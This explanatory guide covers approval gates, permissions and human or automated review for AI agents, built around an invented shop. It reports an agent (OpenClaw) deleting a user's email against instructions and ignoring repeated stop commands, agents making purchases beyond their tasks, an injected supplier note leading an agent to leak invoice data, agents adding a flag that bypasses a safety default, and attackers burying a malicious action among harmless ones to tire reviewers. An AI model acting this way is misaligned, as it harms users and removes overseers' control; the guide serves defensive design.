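In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. It started deleting messages anyway. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

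Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the Meta AI director's entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot targets only messages from before 15 February that aren't on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably too strong.

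The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to free up the model's working memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. That would explain the deletions, but not why the agent kept going after it received new messages to stop.

A shop could repeat this mistake by testing an agent on 20 products and then connecting it to all 4,000. Even without compaction, if the invented shop's agent obeyed "ask first" 99% of the time, it would skip one of its 22 daily approvals every four or five days.

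Yue only wanted suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. With read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

### One price change from proposal to reversal

In the invented shop, the agent has no permission to change prices. It can only file a proposal, and separate software handles the remaining steps. The table shows the steps in the first price cut for the coat that costs the shop $40 and sells for $80.

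| Step | What happens to the coat | What the step prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Proposal | The agent calls "propose price" with the product number, $68 and a reason | A price change that nobody accepted |
| 2. Rule check | Software confirms that $68 is above the $50 minimum and that a 15% cut is within the 20% limit | Staff time spent on prices the shop never allows |
| 3. Stored request | Software saves request 412, "coat, $80 to $68", valid for 24 hours | The agent altering a request that someone is reading |
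| 4. Decision | An employee logs in and accepts request 412 | The agent approving its own proposal |
| 5. Execution | A separate program repeats the rule check, confirms that the price is still $80 and enters $68 | A different price, or the right price on the wrong product |
| 6. Record | The program reads the price back from the shop and saves it with the time and the employee's name | A failed change that looks like a success |
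| 7. Reversal | One click restores $80, provided the price is still $68 | Overwriting a later change |

The employee's decision has to reach the software directly. If the employee types "fine" in a chat and the agent reports this as an approval, the shop is relying on the agent's interpretation. An agent that controls the employee's browser could also click "accept" itself, so it must not have access to any account that can approve requests.

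The request page should let employees reject either a single action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this distinction in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115. An employee who thinks $68 is too low for the coat can reject that price. If the employee doesn't want coats discounted at all this month, the software should store that as a rule, or the agent may propose $69 an hour later. They also recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, so the page should show that any orders placed at $68 will stand.

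Reading the price back matters because a refused change can look successful. Shopify's developer guide *Manage access scopes* warns that when software lacks a permission, the reply can still carry the standard web code for success, with the refusal in the body of the message. A program that checked only the code would record a price of $68 while shoppers still saw $80.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes two coding agents with built-in functions that pause for approval. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the application enforces rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools, commands, file locations and websites. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings and fixed policies with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. Both keep the rules outside the model's instructions,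 as the shop's gate does.

A merchant who builds on such a function should check what happens between the request and the action. If waiting requests are kept only in the computer's memory, a restart could erase them all. If the model writes the command again after approval, the price may change. Saving the request to disk and executing the saved version solves both problems.

### Why an approval expires

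Suppose the agent files the coat's price cut on Monday and nobody opens the request until Thursday. By then the supplier has raised the cost from $40 to $58, which lifts the minimum price to $72.50. The second rule check would reject the proposed $68. But half the coats also sold during a cold spell on Tuesday and Wednesday, which removed the reason for a discount, and no rule covers that. If the request has expired, the agent has to look at the current figures and propose again.

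The invented shop uses two time limits. A price request expires if nobody decides on it within 24 hours, and the old price stays. Once an employee approves a request, the program has ten minutes to make the change, and it can use the approval only once. Without the second limit, a program that crashed on Thursday could restart the following week and enter a price the employee had forgotten.

Refund requests can't just lapse, because a customer is waiting. When one expires, the software hands the case to a named employee.

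### Why a retry must not pay twice

Suppose a reviewer approves a $150 refund on a $400 order. The program sends the instruction and the payment company pays the customer, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The program can't distinguish this from a refund that never started. If it sends a new instruction, the customer receives a total of $300. The rule that refunds can't exceed the price paid doesn't prevent this, because $300 is less than $400.

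To solve this, the program sends the stored request's number with every attempt. A payment system that supports such numbers recognises the second attempt and returns the result of the first without paying again. The number must come from the stored request, because if the program made up a new one for each attempt, the payment system would treat them as separate refunds. If the payment system doesn't support such numbers, the program has to look up the order's refunds before it tries again, and alert an employee if the result is unclear.

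Price changes are easier to repeat safely, because the stored request contains the final price. Setting the coat to $68 twice still leaves it at $68.

The agent can also cause a double payment earlier, when it proposes the refund. If it gets no answer, it may file a second proposal for the same broken plate. The second proposal gets its own number, so the payment system can't detect the repeat. The software should refuse a second proposal for the same item while the first is open, and show the reviewer any earlier refunds on the order.

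### What a connected tool may change on Shopify

None of this protects the shop if the agent can also change prices directly. On Shopify, a connected AI tool can do only what is allowed by both the permissions the merchant grants to the app and those of the person using it. If the app may edit products but the employee may only view them, the tool can't edit them for that employee.

It makes sense to start with read-only access, because access is easier to increase than to reduce. Shopify says that a tool has to request more access, but that a merchant can't reduce the access already granted without uninstalling the app. *Manage access scopes* describes some exceptions, which depend on how the developer built the app. A developer can remove a permission from the app, and merchants can revoke permissions that the developer made optional. If a tool acts for a particular user, the merchant can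 also limit it by narrowing that user's permissions in Shopify's admin pages.

Uninstalling does make a good emergency stop, because it withdraws the agent's access whether or not the agent reads its messages. Yue had no way to do this. Staff then have to check the record for any batch the agent left half finished.

Even the narrowest permission that allows an action may also allow too many others. On Shopify, an app that writes product descriptions needs the "write_products" permission, which covers products, their variants (such as sizes and colours) and collections. Prices belong to the variants, and Shopify lists no separate app permission for them. An agent allowed to correct a spelling mistake in a coat's description may therefore also be able to change the coat's price to a dollar.

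| Where the merchant sets the limit | Can it allow descriptions but not prices? | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App permission | No | The agent can change prices and publish pages |
| User permission | Yes | The agent can still publish pages |
| A narrower tool | Yes | Only what the tool accepts |

User permissions are more precise. In Shopify's *Descriptions of staff permissions*, "Create and edit" lets staff edit products but not their prices, which need the separate "Edit price" permission. Veronica Jeans' *Users and Permissions Shopify 2.0*, a consultant's guide, lists the same split. The merchant could create a user account for the agent with "Create and edit" but not "Edit price". According to Shopify's *Roles*, a user with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, so adding a second role could give the agent "Edit price".

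This approach has two weaknesses. First, "Create and edit" also includes publishing, which needs approval in the invented shop. Second, a user's permissions restrict a tool only when it acts as that user. An app sends an access token, a kind of digital key, with each request, and the token can be online or offline. An online token carries a particular staff member's limits, but *Manage access scopes* notes that a call that fails with an online token can work with an offline one. An agent that runs overnight may well use an offline token. The owner can check whether the limits apply to the agent by having it try to change the price of a hidden test product.

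A narrower tool avoids both weaknesses. In the invented shop, a small program holds the "write_products" permission and gives the agent a tool called "save description draft". The tool accepts only a product number and text, so the agent can't use it to change a price or publish, whatever instructions it receives. The access token must stay where the agent can't read it, and the agent must not also have a general Shopify connection. The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the program.

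### A safety switch within the agent's reach

Some protections look like gates but depend on a setting that the agent controls. Shopify offers developers a command for reading and changing a store's data. According to Shopify's *store execute*, the command makes no changes unless it includes "--allow-mutations". An agent that writes the command can add this flag itself, and Remote OpenClaw's *shopify admin execution*, a third-party copy of instructions for agents, tells agents to do so whenever an operation changes data. The default can prevent an accidental change, but it doesn't require anyone's approval.

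A related command, "app execute", is stricter and changes data only in development stores, which developers use for testing. Shopify says this protects live data, "especially when working with coding agents". But an agent that can also run a less restricted command can still change the live shop.

### Letting a model sort the tools

Yan built and tested a system that uses a model to help decide which tools the gate should hold. A program between the agent and its tools sends each tool's name, description and input format to Claude Sonnet 5, which labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. The program then applies the user's rule for that consequence: allow, ask or never. If several rules apply, the program uses the strictest. If the model fails to answer or reports low confidence, a person decides.

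To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools. After using 20 of them to improve the instructions, Yan tested the model on the other 100. Its labels matched people's 90% of the time for a tool's main action, but only 69% for the full set of actions. A tool that updates an order and emails the customer might get only the first label, and a ban on sending messages would then not block it.

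Yan next simulated a ban on each type of action and counted the errors, with and without sending uncertain cases to a person:

| | Tools that should have been stopped but weren't | Harmless tools stopped or sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's labels alone | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain cases go to a person | 11% | 7% |

Asking a person helped only a little because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for just 3 of the 120 tools, so most mistakes went through without review. An approval prompt also doesn't guarantee that the person will refuse a bad action. In Yan's separate experiment, many participants approved actions that went beyond the task.

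The labels also sometimes changed between runs. Yan had the model classify 20 tools ten times each. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the ten difficult ones varied. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

The error rates are probably higher than a shop would see with ordinary tools, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. But none of the descriptions were written to deceive the model, as a malicious app's might be. The percentages also count tools rather than uses, and if the model mislabels the refund tool, every refund can get past the ban.

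Better labels wouldn't help with a tool that has several uses, such as "update product", because the system labels the tool before seeing what the agent enters. The merchant would have to allow every use or review every use.

A small shop has little reason to take these risks. If its agent has 40 tools and the owner spends three minutes on each, sorting them by hand takes two hours. When an app adds new tools, a model can suggest labels for the owner to check.

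### Which rules need fixed code

An instruction to the agent is enough for a rule if the worst result of ignoring it is a poor draft or proposal. If ignoring the rule could move money, show shoppers a mistake or let private data leave the shop, the rule has to work without the agent's cooperation.

| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never export the customer list | Access permissions | The agent can't export what it can't reach |
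| Only the gate may change prices or send refunds | Access permissions | A second route would make the gate optional |
| Refunds over $100 need approval | Fixed code | The software only has to compare amounts |
| Execute the accepted values once, before they expire | Fixed code | The agent takes no part in this step |
| Product pages must not imply an unproven safety claim | A model's warning, then a person | Fixed code can't judge what a sentence implies |
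| Propose winter stock for clearance before summer stock | Instructions | A person still sees every proposal |

The agent's instructions should also include the limits that the code enforces, so that it doesn't keep making proposals the software will refuse. But if the owner lowers the refund limit from $100 to $75 and forgets to update the instructions, the agent may promise a customer an immediate $90 refund that then has to wait for approval. The software can prevent this by inserting the limit into the instructions from the same setting that the gate uses.

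## Whether human approvers catch errors

The break-even test for approval assumed that a reviewer stops half of the wrong actions. In the three experiments that come closest to checking this, people stopped between 14% and 76% of wrong actions. One experiment involved programming, one a personal assistant, and one office work such as sending files. Because none took place in a working shop, they are better evidence of why reviewers miss errors than of how many a shop's staff would miss.

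### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest experiment used Claude Code, a programming agent that normally asks its user to approve commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an outside research firm had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

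Of the 1,053 testers, only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check, in which a second AI model reads each command and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, seems to have contributed to the missed errors. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who click fastest may also get through the most requests, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

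In the invented shop, two people share 22 requests on an ordinary day, so neither gets near 50. An employee who had to approve the clearance's 60 price cuts one by one would pass 50.

Anthropic also found that its real users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People may reject a plan without having caught an error, since a plan gives them more to disagree with and they may only want it revised. Still, a shop owner will probably think harder about one plan to discount 60 products by 30% until the end of March than about the 43rd of 60 separate price cuts.

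Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making the automated check the default for most subscribers. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers also had nothing to lose because the code wasn't theirs, whereas a shop owner who approves a bad supplier order has to pay for it.

Having something to lose may not help much, though. Real users work on their own projects, and 62% have at some point turned off approval requests or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of programming agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what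 the action would do. Some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. People rarely publish reports about requests they correctly refused, so these numbers don't show how often users catch errors.

### Extras that nobody asked for

Yan tested overreach instead of dangerous commands. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, errands and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. Each person worked under one of three arrangements.

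| | Person approves every action | Model screens actions first | Person sets standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Approved a public post about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

(In the last column, the approval rates cover only the 31 people in each case whose rule was to ask.)

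The model flagged all seven extras, and people then approved 46% of them, so the 53.9% catch rate reflects people's decisions, not the model's. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. People were no stricter when they had ten requests to judge instead of 18.

People who set standing rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the person approved them. Participants also approved actions in 24 of the 56 cases where they had said before the task that the assistant should never do such a thing. A merchant who already knows that the agent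 should never offer store credit for late parcels should therefore ban it rather than require approval, because they might change their mind when asked.

The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 participants from the original recruitment, the standing-rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The difference in the full sample was 20 points. The late recruits therefore don't explain the difference, although only 16 of the 94 had set standing rules. The gap between standing rules and model screening is less certain and may be due to chance.

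Approving an extra action also isn't always a mistake. Of the people asked to review every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have thought it a good idea. They blocked 68% of the other extra actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, no real money was at stake, and people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### Showing how a request came about

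Some requests look correct because the mistake happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

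Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | Also the precise file, recipient or other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
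| Full log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier step, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked evidence | The same facts as the log, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts as linked evidence instead of a log may also have helped, but the evidence for this is weak. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with linked evidence and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with linked evidence, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved the same number of requests with each screen, 7 of 30.

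The better screens also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters in a shop where nearly all requests are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are wrong. At the rates in the table, reviewers with the plain prompt would stop 9 wrong requests and refuse 82 correct ones, while reviewers with linked evidence would stop 15 and refuse 139. If each false rejection costs $30, as assumed earlier for refunds, the 57 extra refusals would cost $1,710. To justify the better screen, the six additional errors it stops would have to cost an average of at least $285 each.

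That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Volunteers who kept seeing bad requests had good reason to be suspicious, and the two screens differed in harmless approvals by only seven requests out of 120. Even so, a merchant who improves the approval screen should count false rejections as well as errors caught.

### A price change with its history

The screen shows the user's instruction word for word and exactly what will happen. It also shows, in one place, the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, with links to supporting evidence that the reviewer can open.

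Suppose the invented shop sells a kettle for $45. The owner tells the agent to match the price of a competitor, Harbour Home, but keep a profit of at least $10 on each kettle. In the morning, the agent imports a supplier's invoice and misreads the unit cost of $32 as $23. In the afternoon, it finds that Harbour Home charges $39 and proposes the same price.

The proposal passes the price limits. A cut of 13% is within the 20% limit, and with a cost of $23 the margin looks like 41%. With the true cost, the minimum price would be $40 and the software would have rejected the change. An employee who sees only "Kettle: $45 to $39, matches competitor" would probably accept it. This version gives them a better chance:

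| Part of the screen | What the employee sees |
| --- | --- |
| Owner's instruction | "Match Harbour Home on the kettle, but keep at least $10 profit" |
| Exact change | Kettle, $45 to $39, as soon as someone approves |
| Combined effect | "At $39, each kettle earns $16, based on a unit cost of $23 imported this morning. Yesterday's cost was $32, which would leave $7." |
| Evidence | Links to the invoice, the previous product record and Harbour Home's page |

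The statement leaves the approval decision to the employee, just as the screen that Hossain and colleagues tested left it to the reviewer. Here the employee notices that the cost has fallen by more than a quarter overnight, opens the invoice and sees $32.

The software has to write the statement from its own records, because the agent is using a mistaken cost of $23 for the kettle and would report a $16 profit. A fixed rule is enough in this case: if a price depends on a figure that changed in the past week, the software should show both the old and new figures.

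A summary can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, and they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice one. In a separate test without people, the software behind their screen recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it had too little information for the other six. The screen should show when information is missing. If the shop has no earlier cost for the kettle, for example, the employee should see "previous cost unknown" instead of a blank.

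### Two costly approvals at Citi

Approvers at a bank have something to lose if they miss an error. In August 2020, Citibank needed to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank's software could complete the transaction only if staff entered it as a full repayment of the loans and sent the principal to an internal account.

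Three people handled the entry that led Citibank to send lenders almost $900 million by mistake, according to the federal court that heard the case in 2021. One typed it in, another checked it, and a manager gave final approval. All three thought that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to fill in three. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million. The court let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

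If three independent reviewers each catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past them all. But at Citibank, the second and third reviewers added nothing because they shared the first person's misunderstanding. A shop that wants a second approver for large supplier orders should have the two approvers check different things. One could compare the order with the stock records while the other checks only the total and the account that will receive the money.

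In 2022, a trader at a London company in the same banking group made a different kind of error, typing 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field when trying to sell $58 million worth of shares. This created a $444 billion order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reconstructs the error minute by minute.

The trader checked the value in a field that depended on a price feed, but the feed was down. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. It then showed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the warnings that could be dismissed. Hard limits blocked $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

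The company had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest of the order, 14 minutes after placing it. The company lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A clearer warning might have helped, but the last window showed the total plainly and the trader still accepted it. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented the incident. The group's New York desk had used one since 2013. A shop's software should likewise show one total at the top of a bulk request, such as "60 prices, largest cut 90%", and refuse totals that no normal request would reach.

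Checking afterwards also failed that morning. The team that usually watched for unusual orders was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed the job to another desk, which didn't act on 284 alerts. Another safeguard, which suspends sales of a share when its price moves too far, was set at 15%. The company had raised the threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it in the two years since. If a merchant loosens a limit for the Christmas season, the software should restore the old one automatically in January.

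Both cases are famous because approval failed. Neither bank's record shows how many mistaken payments and trades its approvers stopped in the same years.

### Why the catch rates differ

The next table applies the break-even formula to the measured catch rates, under the same assumptions that 2% of actions are wrong and a review costs $1.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were wrong | Catch rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
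| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | One per session | 5% | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | $368 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% | $111 |
| Yan, person approves every action | 39% | 59.6% | $84 |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 50% | 75.8% | $66 |

A $2,000 supplier order is worth reviewing at every catch rate in the table. Refunds of $150 are worth reviewing only if the reviewer catches at least a third of the wrong ones, so whether to review them depends on which experiment the shop resembles.

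People caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the reason, but research on visual search supports that explanation. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of this effect disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty clicks. Wolfe's group later found that with more difficult pictures, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

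Judging a refund is a different task from looking for a tool in a picture, so the percentages won't carry over. But errors are rare in the invented shop too. It gets 22 requests a day and 2% are wrong, so each of the two reviewers sees a wrong one about every four or five days. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger under such conditions. Delaying each approved action for a minute, with a button to undo the approval, would at least let reviewers reverse some hasty clicks.

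The reviewers' main task also differed. Yan's participants and the volunteers with the four screens only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming job that the requests kept interrupting. An employee who sets aside an hour for reviews is more like the volunteers, but an owner who approves requests on a phone while packing parcels is more like the testers and should expect to catch perhaps one error in seven.

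The errors also weren't equally easy to judge. A lounge pass is easy to understand, but whether it's a mistake depends partly on the traveller's taste. Judging the danger of a programming command depends on knowing what the command does rather than on taste. Shop requests present both difficulties. Anyone can understand a $20 credit for a late parcel, and reviewers may approve it because it seems kind. A wrong unit cost is a clear error, but only someone who has seen the invoice can recognise it.

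### Letting software review instead

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test its catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to accept a bad action. A quick filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower step then rechecks them.

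The second step greatly reduces false alarms but lets more errors through:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real work) | Overreaching actions missed (52 from real work) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

For a shop agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, a rate of 0.4% would mean four unnecessary interruptions a day. The 17% is less certain because it rests on only 52 actions, all of which an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. The sample excludes errors that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to detect.

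Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions where people approved the commands, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a method, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did or the care they took.

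When the automated check misses an error, it has usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user agreed to it. Suppose the owner says "clear the winter stock" and approves a 30% cut to the parka. A week later, the agent proposes halving the price of winter boots. The automated check might treat the instruction and the earlier approval as permission. The owner knows whether "clear" meant half price, which is a good reason to send such requests to the owner rather than to just any employee.

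An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent, as Project Vend's AI manager did. The model that checks Claude Code's actions is also a Claude model, and neither of Anthropic's reports compares it with another company's model reviewing the same actions. Another company's model may help, although it may still make some of the same mistakes.

In Anthropic's experiment, having a person check whatever the software let through would have added very little. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers who saw those commands stopped only six, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the software missed tended to be harder for people to catch too. A person adds more if they look at evidence that the software doesn't have,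 such as a customer's photo or the supplier's answer on the phone.

Letting people overrule the software could do more harm. The testers accepted 800 of the 937 commands that the software blocked. They didn't know about the blocks, and a warning might have changed some of their answers. But Yan's participants approved almost half of the extras that a model had referred to them. If a model stops an action in the invented shop, the approval request therefore gives the reason, such as "40 of these 60 products are not winter stock", so that the employee has a specific claim to check.

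Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it doesn't present the automated check as a substitute for a careful person. Its experiment compared the check with typical reviewers, and reviewers at a shop with few requests and good evidence on the screen could do better than those in the experiment. If staff are approving hundreds of small changes a day, the automated check would probably do better than they do.

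Some merchants may get an automated reviewer without choosing one. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use an automated reviewer by default in new sessions, instead of asking the user to approve each action. An owner who has connected Claude to a Shopify store may want to check this setting before the next price change, because Claude may now make the change without the owner's approval.

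## Testing the gate and changing an action's tier

A gate works well only if its reviewers have enough time. The invented shop's two reviewers have 240 minutes a day, enough for 120 reviews, but they also have to fit other work into that time.

| Work on an ordinary day | Number | Staff time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds, prices, supplier orders, pages and bulk edits awaiting approval | 22 | 44 minutes |
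| Messages that mention a guarantee or refund | 15 | 30 minutes |
| Handoffs | 15 | 120 minutes |
| Later check of the agent's refusals | 5 | 10 minutes |
| Total | | 204 minutes |

That leaves 36 minutes, enough for 18 more reviews, and somebody still has to check the day's tag corrections. The staff are already using 85% of their time, but an owner who counted only the 37 approvals would think they were using a third.

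*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer and tier. If requests exceed it, the shop should slow the agent down, pause its less important work or add a reviewer. In the invented shop, each reviewer decides at most 25 requests a day. Reviewers handle refunds first because customers are waiting, and leave price changes and product pages over the limit until the next day.

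### Why sending everything to a person can backfire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens without such a limit. A reviewer in the model is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% after 25 requests, 50% after 50 and 20% after 65.

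An AI model gave a risk score to each of 125 actions by programming agents. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran immediately. Lowering the threshold sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer but also tires the reviewer sooner, so lowering it past a certain point lets more dangerous actions through.

| Capacity | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
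| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores came from a real model, but the reviewer's fatigue was simulated, and no human reviewers took part. One person labelled the actions as safe or dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its main result follows from the assumed fatigue curve: if people tired in this way, full review would be less safe than partial review. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they missed most of them even at the start, when the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes.

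The percentages are also a poor guide to a shop. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, compared with an assumed 2% in the invented shop. The model must immediately either run an action or send it to a tired reviewer, while a shop can leave a price cut until the morning.

If each of the shop's reviewers can make 25 decisions a day before tiring, they wouldn't tire on an ordinary day, when each makes about 19. Reviewing the 60 clearance prices separately would raise that to about 49 and lower their reliability to 52% by the end of the day.

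The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated people become more accurate before they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95%, then falls towards 50% and recovers fully overnight. The two models differ on whether the first request of the day gets the best attention. A shop can find out by recording when in the session each missed error occurred.

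Fraudsters can also exploit reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the gate sent only 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. In a shop, somebody could file dozens of small claims before a large one. Showing reviewers the largest requests first would make this attack less effective.

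A little evidence from outside simulations supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which sending selected cases to people raised detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% compared with reviewing everything. It cautions that the figure comes from one comparison at one setting.

### Planting errors in the queue

The direct way to measure a catch rate is with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong requests that the software mixes in with real ones. Each has a mark that reviewers can't see, and the program that executes approved requests blocks any request with that mark.

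Seeded errors should look like mistakes the agent could make, and errors it has already made are better than invented ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of an AI reviewer, planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with two digits swapped. A shop could plant last month's stock count, another product's unit cost or a refund of $91 instead of $19.

For years, airports have tested screeners with software that projects pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88%. By their ratings, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw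 or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The catch rate may therefore be high partly because some of the tests were easy to spot. A shop could likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch bad refunds if every seeded refund came from a customer called "Test".

Seeding also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search a screen for letters that rarely appeared. They added extra trials that always contained a target letter, and told the students afterwards where it was. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment with two kinds of target, students got no better at finding one kind when only the other appeared in the extra trials.

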